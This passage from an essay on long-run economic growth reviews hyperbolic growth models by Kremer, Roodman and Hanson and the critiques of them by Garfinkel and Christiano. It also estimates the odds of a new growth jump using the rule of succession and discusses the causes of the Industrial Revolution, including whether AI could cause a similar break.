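| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
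| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.007 | 0 |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by size. The Americas had cities and calendars, Australia had hunters with boomerangs, and Tasmania lacked even boomerangs. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order only one time in 24, or one in 120 with Flinders Island included.

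This comparison is ingenious, and it does not depend on population figures for 5000 BCE. But it covers only five places, and a larger landmass also has more wild plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors had no effect. The model also fits the densities less well than the ranking. To get from the population density of 10,000 BCE to the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer needs a value of c about six times as large as his regressions give. Even with that value, the model predicts only 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of the figure in his table. Kremer suggests that errors in the early population figures and differences in land quality may explain part of the gap.

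### From people to output

Kremer and von Foerster both worked with numbers of people. David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, applied the same idea to gross world product in Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Leaving aside random shocks and depreciation, his equation is

growth rate = s × y^B,

where y is gross world product, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. If B is 1, growth is proportional to size, as in Kremer's simple model.

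Any B above 0 leads to infinity in a finite time. When output doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^B, so the next doubling takes less time by the same factor. Because each doubling time is a fixed fraction of the one before, the doubling times add up to a finite total, as in the earlier example of hyperbolic growth. The total wait is 1 divided by B times the starting growth rate. For an economy that starts at 3 percent a year:

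| B | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | never |
| 0.1 | 93% | 333 |
| 0.55 | 68% | 61 |
| 1 | 50% | 33 |

Roodman's preferred estimate, from data starting in 10,000 BCE, is a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

Roodman's main technical advance is to build random shocks into the growth process itself, since wars, plagues and lucky inventions affect everything that comes after them. He used mathematics that economists had developed for pricing financial options, which let him simulate history many times. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) shows twenty such runs, all starting from the output of 10,000 BCE. In one, output explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it still has not by 5000 CE. The real path stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of a larger set of 10,000 runs.

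Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but they made little difference. Starting from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that no explosion ever comes. That probability assumes the model is correct, and the model appears to overstate current growth. With a B of 0.55, reaching infinity in 28 years requires initial growth of about 6.5 percent a year, but world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7 percent a year. Starting from that rate would move the date to about 2068.

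Roodman does not expect infinite output either, and takes that prediction as a sign that the model omits something that becomes important when growth is fast. When he added natural resources to a related model and let production use them up, output shot up and then collapsed to almost nothing. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could grow or shrink sharply.

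Roodman also used his model to test directly whether the Industrial Revolution was a break. He fitted it only to data up to 1700 and simulated growth to 1820. Real output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths, for a p-value of about 0.1. That is weak evidence by itself, but when he repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time giving the model all the earlier data, output was again above the 90th percentile. Three such results in a row should happen by chance about once in a thousand tries. Roodman tested fourteen dates, which makes a chance run like this more likely, but he still concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Output at the four most recent dates, all since 1990, was low relative to the model's predictions. The long curve runs through the middle of the data partly because it is too low for the nineteenth century and too high for recent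 decades.

### How much of the early record is guesswork?

All of these curves depend on figures for the distant past. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* found most of these figures extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

The datasets also don't confirm one another, because they share a source. Kremer and Roodman both take their populations from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Maddison used the atlas to fill gaps in his data and relied heavily on it for everything before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Roodman calculated output by multiplying population by income per person, and for most dates before 1500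 he assumed that income rose and fell with population. His output series for the ancient world is therefore largely derived from the same population data.

An error in a single population estimate can make the acceleration before 1500 disappear. Kremer's table puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On those figures, growth rose from 0.037 percent a year before the year 1 to 0.061 percent after it. If the true population in the year 1 was 50 percent higher, at 255 million, growth would instead have slowed from 0.042 percent a year to 0.034 percent. Roodman uses an uncertainty range of 75 percent either way for that year, so an error of that size is quite possible.

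Roodman checked whether errors in the old data affect his results by raising all the early figures together, then lowering them all together. B only moved between 0.49 and 0.62. This is reassuring about errors that all run in the same direction, but it doesn't cover the case that matters most here, in which the figure for one date is wrong and those for neighbouring dates are right.

Garfinkel also fitted an equation like Roodman's to population data ending in 1700, so that industrial growth could not influence the result. The confidence interval for the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes zero, so the data are consistent with a constant growth rate before industrialization. He puts little weight on the result because the data are bad.

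Archaeology might provide independent evidence. The number of radiocarbon-dated remains a region has from each century may be a rough guide to how many people lived there. Garfinkel collected studies of this kind and found that they often show separate bursts of growth in different regions, which the studies link to the start of intensive farming. Roodman called this his favourite part of Garfinkel's work. Others are less convinced, because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind, so a jump in the count need not be a jump in population. Garfinkel himself gives about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for deciding between a long acceleration and a few separate jumps.

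Garfinkel's alternative is a phase transition, a one-off change from one kind of economy to another. He points out how much changed between farming and industrial societies. Before industry, most people farmed, nearly all power came from plants and muscles, news travelled no faster than a horse or a ship, few people could read, and organised research hardly existed. It would be odd if one equation with the same constants described both kinds of society. His summary says the phase transition is at least as consistent with the evidence as the long acceleration, though he later says in the discussion under his post that he isn't very confident in either.

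### Christiano and Roodman reply

In his reply to Garfinkel, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are mostly noise, but disagreed that this favours separate jumps over a long acceleration.

One of Christiano's arguments is that continuous acceleration is the simpler model. It needs only s and B, plus some noise, while a history of three constant growth rates (foraging, farming and industry, as in Hanson's account) needs the three rates and the two dates at which they switch. A model with more adjustable numbers will fit almost any data better, so a good fit is less impressive. Garfinkel replied that historians' accounts of what changed deserve at least as much weight as a preference for simple equations. He added that when growth has recently sped up, an accelerating curve is often the simplest one that fits, but extrapolating it usually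 gives bad predictions because what happened was a single change. Christiano's argument is stronger in the abstract, but Roodman's simple model fits the nineteenth century poorly, and that is the period in dispute.

Christiano also pointed to the data since 1500, which are the best we have. Growth kept speeding up for centuries, and a sudden switch between two constant rates fits this pattern badly. Garfinkel answered that nobody should expect a clean switch in world totals, since a new kind of economy spreads unevenly from country to country. The income record supports him. British growth picked up more than a century before East Asia's, and adding together many countries that change at different times produces a gradual curve. Garfinkel also noted that much of the population growth after 1500 probably came from the introduction of maize and potatoes from the Americas, a single event that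 would look like part of a trend.

Christiano's most striking argument is about growth before the year 1. If the economy grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have made it about 13,000 times larger. Working backwards from Kremer's figure of 170 million people in the year 1, that would leave about 13,000 people worldwide in 10,000 BCE. Nobody believes the population was that small, so growth must have sped up at some point.

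But Christiano himself showed that the number depends heavily on how much the economy grew between the year 0 and 1500. If it only doubled, the same reasoning implies that it grew about 100-fold over the previous 10,000 years, which he finds far more plausible. So the argument rules out a constant growth rate only if the figures for the year 0 are roughly right, and he had already agreed that they may not be. The argument also does not distinguish a steady acceleration from a farming era with several bursts of growth.

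Roodman objected that much of Garfinkel's case tested whether B equals 1, the value in Kremer's simple model, when a singularity depends on whether B is above 0. Even a B of 0.55 leads to infinity. Garfinkel agreed that this was "a completely valid criticism". His own regression gave an interval for B from −0.2 to 0.5, which counts strongly against a value of 1. But the interval includes both 0, which never leads to infinity, and values such as 0.1 and 0.4, which do. The data before 1700 therefore leave open whether B is above 0.

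Roodman and Garfinkel disagree less than their exchange suggests. Roodman thinks it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all such episodes are over. Garfinkel thinks another jump is quite possible. Judging from history, Christiano says "maybe, maybe not" to a coming take-off, which he considers an important change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

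### How the loop ended

Even if output accelerated smoothly, the jump in living standards still needs an explanation. Kremer's full model provides one by dropping the assumption that population adjusts at once. When technology improves slowly, population keeps up and incomes stay near their old level, as in the village. But as the number of inventors rises, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, and income per person rises. Total output can therefore accelerate smoothly while income per person stays flat for a long time and then climbs steeply. The Industrial Revolution was a break in living standards, even if it wasn't one in output.

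The blogger Scott Alexander popularised this reading in his essay *1960*, which he based on a conversation with Christiano. He plots how long the world economy took to double at each date. The points fall close to a straight line that reaches zero early in the twenty-first century, and he sees no sign of the Industrial Revolution on the graph. In his account, growth mostly produced more people before the Industrial Revolution and mostly made people richer after it. The doubling times stopped falling around 1960.

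Alexander warns that his case depends on looking at heavily transformed graphs and ignoring a lot of outliers. His British series fits an accelerating curve only between about 1650 and 1850. Roodman's test is also more reliable than judging by eye, because a century of unusually fast growth can be hard to see on a logarithmic graph that covers thousands of years. Roodman found such a century.

Alexander is wrong that von Foerster's formula stopped working in 1960. By Kremer's figures, the population grew by about 2.0 percent a year in the 1960s, faster than the formula's 1.6 percent. Growth dropped slightly below the formula's rate in the 1970s, and the total population fell below the formula's prediction only in the 1990s. But Alexander is right about the turning point. Roodman dates the peak in world population growth to 1968, at 2.1 percent a year, and the rate has halved since.

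Population growth slowed because people had fewer children as they became richer. Women had 4.97 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. At low incomes, extra money had meant more surviving children. At higher incomes, Kremer explains, parents' time is worth more, so each child costs them more in lost earnings, and schooling becomes more important. He therefore assumes that population growth first rises with income and then declines. In his full model, technology improves faster than population grows, so incomes rise, births fall, and population growth slows without any famine or disaster. Kremer notes in a footnote that without this slowdown, his simple equation would give an infinite population in finite time.

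Falling births do not explain everything, however. In Kremer's simple model, the growth rate of technology depends on the number of people. There are now well over twice as many as in 1960, so technology should be improving more than twice as fast as it was then, but it isn't. The economist Charles Jones had proposed a change that removes this problem by assuming that new ideas become harder to find as more of them are known. A fixed number of inventors then makes slower and slower progress, and the number has to keep growing to hold the rate steady. The rate of progress therefore depends on how fast the population grows rather than on its size.

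Kremer shows that Jones's version still produces accelerating population growth under Malthusian conditions. It can also produce steady growth once births have fallen, so a single account covers both eras. He finds parameter values that match both the old acceleration and modern technological growth of 2 percent a year, but he chose two values to fit two facts, so the match doesn't test the theory.

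American history does not fit well with the theory that population growth drives income growth. Roodman points out that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at much the same pace. Defenders of the theory can reply that Americans also use ideas from abroad and that a growing share of people work in research. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean that population alone is a poor guide to the number of inventors.

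For most of history, extra output fed extra people, and some of them had ideas. Now most of it buys machines and comfort, which don't automatically add inventors. As Alexander puts it, "tractors can't invent things". He thinks that AI able to do research could restore the link between output and ideas. Unless something does, there is no reason to extend the old curve to infinity, even if it describes the past correctly.

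## What odds of another jump can history alone support?

If growth moved in jumps and not as one long acceleration, history alone supports odds from one in a thousand to nearly one in two that world output will jump to a faster growth rate within the next hundred years. The figure depends mostly on whether one measures the past in centuries or in doublings of output. The odds for living standards are even less certain because farming raised output without raising living standards, which leaves only one past jump to reason from instead of two.

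### Hanson's growth modes

The most thorough attempt to forecast the next jump from earlier ones is by Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000. He fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Each growth mode has its own constant rate, and a new mode grows inside the old economy until it outweighs it. If x is the output of the old mode and y the output of the new one, total output is

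(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

When *a* is 1, the two outputs add together. A large *a* makes the changeover abrupt, and a value close to 0 makes it very slow. In Hanson's preferred fit, *a* is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He finds this plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming in return.

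| Mode | Doubling time | Outweighs the earlier economy from | Growth in output due to the mode | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 480-fold | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 190-fold | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 580-fold by 2000 | about 140 times |

Hanson calculates the speed-up for hunting by comparing the growth rate under hunting with that of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. He treats brain growth as the relevant growth mode before there was a human economy.

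To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that its speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three past speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. Even at the slowest of these rates, the economy would grow by a larger factor within six years of the new mode becoming noticeable than it did in the previous two million years. In the abstract of the later version, he writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days rather than years.

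The timing is much less precise than the speed. If the industrial mode ended after multiplying output by as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Both dates had passed when Hanson revised the paper. Using brain growth as the guide gives 2072, and a different way of counting growth within each mode gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

### How much evidence is behind the modes?

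Hanson had 54 data points, only two of them from before 10,000 BC. One is a population of half a million, which he took from a 1984 paper by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss and dated to 750,000 BC. Roodman checked the arithmetic and found that Weiss's assumptions about land area and population density give 9.65 million people. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily agreed that the paper probably contained a mistake. With the larger number, the population in 750,000 BC would be more than twice that in 10,000 BC, so the population would have shrunk during the hunting mode.

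The other 52 points come from DeLong's series, one of only two attempts to estimate long-run world growth that What We Owe the Future considers close to best practice. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), DeLong multiplied population by income per person. He had no income figures for before 1820, so he inferred them from the rate of population growth, using the relationship between the two in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In comments he added to Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint, he describes this kind of inference as making data up "out of thin air". The early points are therefore mostly population estimates, with the weaknesses described in the previous section.

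Better data would improve the forecast of the next growth mode only a little, because the forecast depends on the number of past transitions rather than the number of data points. There are only three transitions, and one of them concerns animal brains. In his note on Cold Takes, Karnofsky sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern in timing or speed, but he still finds Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess.

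Hanson's forecasts changed a good deal with his methods. When he announced the first version of the paper in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), he expected a new mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), he used the supply of and demand for investment to estimate that the change was about 150 years away.

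The growth-mode model has some success in describing growth once a mode is under way. A simpler version, which adds four exponential curves together, predicts from data up to 1900 alone that output would grow 35-fold by 2000. Output grew 37-fold in DeLong's series. The preferred version predicts only a 22-fold increase.

Growth since 2000 is another test, and the preferred version does badly on it. When two modes are equal in size, total output grows at the average of their rates, which implies growth of about 5.5 percent a year in 2020. Measured growth averaged 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019. DeLong's allowance for new kinds of goods would add about 0.7 percentage points, still leaving growth well below the prediction. Christiano noticed the same problem, remarking that Hanson's model is "still surprised by the great stagnation".

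### Centuries, births or doublings

A simpler calculation needs no curves. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event from a short record. If the event has happened in s out of n periods, the chance that it happens in the next period is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

This is the rule of succession. It assumes that the chance of a jump is the same in every period, and that we considered every possible value of that chance equally likely before looking at the record.

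*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 3,000 centuries, and the growth of world output has jumped twice, first with farming and then with industry. The chance of a jump in the next century is therefore 3 / 3,002, or 0.1 percent.

The same rule gives a very different answer when the periods are doublings of output. Roodman estimates that gross world product grew from $0.40 billion in 300,000 BCE to $73,640 billion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. That is a factor of about 184,000, or 17.5 doublings, so the chance of a jump during the next doubling is 3 / 19.5, or 15 percent. DeLong's two main series contain 18.8 and 16.8 doublings, which give chances of 14 and 16 percent.

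If output grows by 3 percent a year, four doublings take about 94 years. Each doubling that passes without a jump adds one to n, so the chance of a jump falls slightly, from 15.4 percent in the first doubling to 13.3 percent in the fourth. The chance of at least one jump in the four doublings is 46 percent.

Counting births is a compromise between the two. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé 2026) uses 134 million births a year, or 13.4 billion a century. The Population Reference Bureau's total of 117 billion births so far equals 8.7 such centuries, so the rule gives a 28 percent chance of a jump in the next century. With the Random Lives total of 66 billion, the chance is 43 percent.

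| Unit of history | Periods so far | Chance in the next period | Chance in about a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Century | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 13.4 billion births | 4.9 to 8.7 | 28% to 43% | 28% to 43% |
| Doubling of world output | 17.5 | 15% | 46% |

The answers differ so much because growth was so uneven over time. On Roodman's figures, output doubled only twice between 300,000 and 10,000 BCE, which is 96 percent of the time from 300,000 BCE to 2019. It doubled eight times between 10,000 BCE and 1700, and another seven and a half times by 2019. Measuring history in doublings instead of centuries therefore gives the early period very little weight, and makes a single century now count as much as hundreds of thousands of years then.

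Measuring in centuries assumes that a jump was as likely in 200,000 BCE as in 1750. That is hard to believe if jumps depend on what people know and how many of them are trying new things. Hanson suggests that a new mode may need an economy of a certain size, or that a larger economy may offer more chances to discover one. Either idea would be a reason to count in doublings instead. But Garfinkel suspects that human evolution and changes in climate explain most of the rises and falls in population before farming. If such factors also set off farming, the size of the economy may have mattered little.

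The estimate also depends less on the starting date when it is counted per doubling rather than per century. If the count begins with Hanson's first hunters two million years ago, the chance per century is 0.015 percent. If it begins in 10,000 BCE and includes only the Industrial Revolution, the chance per century is 1.6 percent, about a hundred times as high. Over the same range of starting dates, the chance per doubling stays between 11 and 15 percent.

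Someone applying the rule in 1700, with farming as the only precedent, would have put the chance of a jump in the next century at 0.07 percent. Counting in doublings, they would have put the chance of a jump during the next doubling, which was nearly complete by 1820, at about 17 percent. Counting in doublings works better here too, but this is a single test, and someone in 1700 could not have known which unit to choose.

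Counting history in doublings of output gives some support to expecting another jump, but it also gives more weight to recent decades without one, as a commenter on Garfinkel's post points out. Output has doubled three times since 1960 without a jump in growth. That counts for more than the whole period before farming, when output doubled only twice.

Christiano prefers to count this way. He would start from a significant chance of acceleration during each doubling of output, then raise the odds of stagnation because growth has been slowing for decades. His "maybe, maybe not" roughly matches the 46 percent.

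Garfinkel, who is more sceptical of a long acceleration, still thinks that two past jumps imply a better than even chance of at least one more. He sets no deadline, and says the exact figure depends on one's prior assumptions. The rule of succession is one way to get such a figure. The two growth modes that have ended, hunting and farming, both gave way to faster ones. With two successes in two periods, the rule gives a 3/4 chance that industry will do the same.

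But historians divide the past into these eras because growth jumped between them, so every finished era was bound to end in a jump. That makes two out of two much weaker evidence that the current era will end in one too. And even if there is a three in four chance that growth will jump again at some time, the next jump might not come until the year 5000.

### Farming doesn't count for living standards

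History offers only one precedent for a further jump in living standards, which is industrialization. The earlier jump in output, from farming, supported more people without making the average person better off. In Equitable Growth's reprint, DeLong reports that men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 inches both before farming and today. He finds no consistent trend in heights between the invention of farming and the industrial age.

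Counting one past jump instead of two lowers the chance of another from 0.1 to 0.07 percent per century, and from 15 to 10 percent per doubling. The change looks small only because the "+ 1" in the formula acts like an extra jump that nobody has observed. With one real jump, half of the estimate comes from that addition.

A single past jump is too little evidence for a precise estimate of how often jumps occur. If there was one jump in 17.5 doublings, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from one jump every 700 doublings to one every three. The chance of another jump over the next four doublings could then be anywhere from 0.6 to 72 percent. With two past jumps, the interval for the rate narrows to between one every 72 doublings and one every two and a half, which is still too wide for a useful forecast. Both intervals also assume that the rate has stayed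 the same since the Stone Age.

In Hanson's simpler version, which has three jumps in the human economy, the chance of another jump rises to 21 percent per doubling. This version needs an extra growth mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, to match the gradual rise in growth after 1730. Industry then takes over in 1903. Hanson had no good interpretation of the extra mode and preferred the version without it, but the two fit the data almost equally well.

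The historical record also has a selection effect, because people who compile statistics on economic growth live after growth has taken off. When Roodman fitted his model to a million years of data, it implied a 98 percent chance that the human economy would never take off. He thinks the model is surely incomplete, but notes that nobody could have written such a paper in a world where the take-off had failed. Even if jumps are rare, any society able to count them will find at least one in its past, so its count will tend to exaggerate how often they happen.

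Mokyr describes the Industrial Revolution as a phase transition. If he is right, the centuries before and after 1750 are not like repeated tosses of the same coin, so the rule of succession does not apply to them.

### Two percent growth can't last either

Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* (2021) argues that even with such poor evidence, we shouldn't treat continued growth of about 2 percent a year as the default, because growth at this pace is recent and can't continue for very long by historical standards.

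If the economy grew 2 percent a year for another 8,200 years, less time than has passed since farming began, it would be about 3×10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Karnofsky also cites a calculation that energy use growing 2.3 percent a year would reach the output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

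He concludes that growth must eventually change. It could slow down or stop as ideas and resources run out. It could speed up and reach the limits sooner, within about 250 years if the economy doubled every year. Or a disaster could destroy so much that growth never returns to its present level.

A reader objects that economic value is not the same as material. People pay for stories, music and advice, and a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. This is a fair point about the next few centuries, but it is much less convincing over 8,200 years, because people would have to value each atom's contribution more than everything the world now produces. Another reader replies that even computation is physically limited by how much information a region of space can hold.

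The argument establishes that growth at the present rate must end, but gives little indication of when. Another century of 2 percent growth would make the economy about seven times larger, which is nowhere near a limit set by the number of atoms. If growth at this rate had to end within the next 8,200 years, and every century were equally likely, the chance of it ending in the coming century would be only 1.2 percent. That is twelve times the chance of a jump estimated by counting centuries, but it also includes slowdowns and collapses. "No break" is still a reasonable forecast for one lifetime, though it needs its own evidence and becomes impossible over thousands of years.

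### A break could also be downward

The American economist Robert Gordon expects growth to fade. In his view, the great inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries brought changes that can happen only once, such as a city's first running water, electric light and motor traffic, and nothing since has changed daily life as much. Mokyr summarises Gordon and the economist Tyler Cowen as believing that technological progress is now too exhausted to overcome the other forces holding growth back.

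Mokyr disagrees. He argues that three things slowed growth before 1750: population growth used up the gains from better technology, rulers and armies seized wealth wherever it accumulated, and people had little idea why their techniques worked. Productivity has since grown faster than population, and science now explains far more of what engineers and doctors do. He therefore finds "no technological reason" for growth in economic welfare to slow down.

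Gordon points out that measured productivity growth has been poor since 2006. Mokyr replies that statisticians designed GDP for an economy of wheat and steel, and that it misses much of the benefit of digital goods and better products. But the statistics missed some of the benefit in the past as well, so this can explain a slowdown only if the missing part has grown. Mokyr thinks it has, and his examples include LED lights, which last 30 to 50 times as long as incandescent bulbs. Such examples show that the problem is real, but not that it is large enough to explain the whole slowdown. Still, Gordon's case has a similar weakness to the case for another jump, since we can't tell from one set of inventions that happened once whether a different set will follow.

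Mokyr is less confident about institutions, because bad politics has ended growth many times:

- The southern Netherlands grew rich in the early sixteenth century, until Spanish soldiers and heavy taxes from Madrid ruined them.
- War in the seventeenth century devastated southern Germany after a century of considerable growth.
- The Dutch Republic stopped growing in the eighteenth century under the weight of war debts, hostile trade policies abroad and profiteering at home.
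- Living standards in China collapsed after 1840.

These reversals were regional. The world as a whole has had no lasting collapse in the 120 centuries since 10,000 BCE, so the rule of succession gives a 0.8 percent chance of one in the next century. That figure is probably too low, because nobody would be left to record a collapse that killed everyone, and nuclear weapons have existed for less than one of those centuries. Naudé quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, based on an assessment of particular dangers, that there is a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century.

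Naudé argues that the Industrial Revolution began humanity's final phase. He lists six unlikely steps it required: a large population, knowledge, smaller families with better-educated children, suitable institutions, a culture that valued useful science, and cheap energy. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised a model of the evolution of intelligent life in which an event that needs several unlikely steps usually happens late in the time available for it. Naudé concludes that industry arrived late in humanity's lifespan, and that we may be in the last 10 to 20 percent of that lifespan.

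This does not justify much alarm, even if the model is right. If the 300,000 years so far are 80 to 90 percent of the total, humanity has between 33,000 and 75,000 years left. The evidence for six steps is also poor. When Naudé fitted the model to published estimates of world output for the years 1 to 1700, he got 0.6 steps instead of six. He then calculated what output would have had to be to produce six.

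Another of his arguments assumes that we are living at a random moment in the history of industrial civilisation, which he dates from 1700. The 95 percent interval for its remaining time is 8 to about 13,000 years. The chance that it ends within a century is 23 percent, which is 100 years divided by the 426 it would have lasted by then. This covers every kind of ending, including replacement by something faster. But the method uses only the age of industrial civilisation, so it would give the same odds for any other 326-year-old institution.

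Naudé forecasts that growth will end within 400 years because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If energy use keeps growing by 2.3 percent a year, in 400 years it will exceed all the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, and the average surface temperature will be about 83°C. If a superintelligent AI raised economic growth to 35 percent a year and energy use rose almost as fast, he calculates that the oceans would boil in about 26 years. He appears to have divided by the wrong growth rate, and his own assumptions give 30 years. Either way, the calculation shows that there is a limit to how much energy people can use on Earth, but not that civilisation will collapse. People could stop increasing their energy use long before the oceans boiled, and output could continue to grow if each unit of it needed less energy.

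## What caused the Industrial Revolution, and could AI do something similar?

AI could cause something like the Industrial Revolution if it makes production less dependent on human labour, much as coal and steam helped make it less dependent on land. Counting past jumps in living standards can't show whether this will happen, because a count leaves out their causes. Historians still disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution, but there is now good evidence that the reduced dependence on land was a large part of it. AI is only partly comparable, because labour has far more uses than land had and the change in Britain took about a century.

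### High wages, cheap coal and useful knowledge

Robert Allen explains the Industrial Revolution by prices. Allen (2010), in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, asks why people developed spinning machines, coal-smelted iron and the steam engine in Britain and not in France, the Netherlands or China. These inventions saved labour by using more capital and fuel, and Britain had expensive labour and cheap fuel. He finds that British wages were high in four senses:

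- Measured in silver, they were higher by the eighteenth century than almost anywhere else in the world.
- Labourers in north-western Europe earned about four times what a family needed for a bare diet of grain and beans. In much of Asia and in southern and central Europe, a full-time labourer earned roughly enough for that diet and no more.
- Compared with the cost of machines and buildings, English wages rose well above those in Strasbourg or Vienna.
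- Compared with the price of energy, wages in Newcastle, on the northern coalfield, were very high.

Allen's test case is the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that let one person spin several threads at once. In *The Industrial Revolution in miniature*, he calculates that using one was profitable in Britain but not in France or India, so developing it was worth the cost only in Britain. Allen (2011) adds that improvements eventually made the new machines worth using abroad too. But his long international comparisons use the pay of building labourers, who were nearly all men. Most hand spinners were women, so his argument about the jenny also needs evidence that spinners were expensive to employ.

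Joel Mokyr gives more weight to knowledge, and his work on the subject won him half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025) summarizes his argument that inventions keep leading to further inventions only if people can explain scientifically why they work and society is open to change. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* describes the two kinds of useful knowledge in his theory. Propositional knowledge explains why something works, and prescriptive knowledge consists of practical instructions, such as a recipe. A brewer can follow a good recipe for life, but without knowing what yeast does, he can improve it only by trial and error.

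Allen thinks this overrates science. He grants that the Scientific Revolution supplied a couple of key ideas, but he thinks the inventions came mostly from long, costly engineering work on ideas that were often banal. He also doubts that Britain had a uniquely commercial culture. For example, in 1704 an officer on an East India Company ship found that betel nut from Burma sold in Canton at a 50 percent profit, and the officer was sure that Chinese merchants had since flooded the market and brought the price down.

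The two accounts can be reconciled because they explain different things. The prices Allen emphasizes explain why people invented these machines in Britain. Progress then continued, unlike after earlier bursts of invention, because of the knowledge Mokyr emphasizes. Both causes could operate again with AI. Employers in rich countries pay high wages, so they would save money by replacing workers with AI, and AI that does research would add to useful knowledge. But neither account implies a particular rate of growth.

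### English productivity began to grow around 1600

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) is a careful attempt to date the start of growth. For the years 1250 to 1870, it estimates England's productivity, meaning how much people could produce from a given amount of land, labour and capital. It relies mainly on the real daily wages of unskilled building workers and the size of the population, both of which historians know fairly well for such a long period. Before 1540, the population figures come from village and manor records.

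Their simplest model is an equation for wages:

wage = (1 − α) × A × (land ÷ workers)^α.

Here A is productivity, and α measures how much output depends on land. The amount of land is fixed, so if productivity stays the same, wages fall whenever the number of workers rises. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, after the Black Death had struck, they find that a 1 percent fall in population raised wages by about 0.7 percent.

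Given this relationship, any change in wages that population can't explain must come from productivity. By 1630, after England had recovered from the plagues, its population and wages were almost exactly what they had been in 1300, so productivity had not grown. After that, wages and population rose together, which can't happen without higher productivity.

The full model adds capital and lets population respond to income and plagues. From 1760, it also uses data on land rents and the capital stock, so the importance of land can change.

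| Period | Productivity growth per decade | Same, if land had stayed as important as before |
|---|---|---|
| 1250 to 1600 | 0% | 0% |
| 1600 to 1800 | 2% | 3% |
| After 1810 | 5% | 16% |

Productivity grew only about 0.5 percent a year even after 1810, when growth sped up. It was 95 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500. In an earlier series by Gregory Clark, productivity had hardly changed since the fifteenth century, but Bouscasse and colleagues found that part of the difference between the two series came from an error in his figures for the 1540s.

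The start date of 1600 is less certain than the headline suggests. The simple version of Bouscasse and colleagues' model gives a 60 percent chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73 percent chance that it began before 1680, though the fuller versions strongly favour 1600. If growth did begin in 1600, it started well before steam power and almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which limited the power of the English crown and which some economists regard as the origin of modern growth.

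In *Discussion of "When did Growth Begin?"* (2023), which comments on an earlier draft, the political economist James Robinson calls it a very strong assumption that medieval employers competed for workers and paid them what they added to output. He notes that many peasants held land by custom and farmed it in common, and cites women's wages after the Black Death as further evidence. Bouscasse and colleagues reply that underpaying workers by a constant proportion would not affect their results. The model would overestimate productivity growth if employers gradually began to pay workers closer to what they produced, but Bouscasse and colleagues expect the error to be small.

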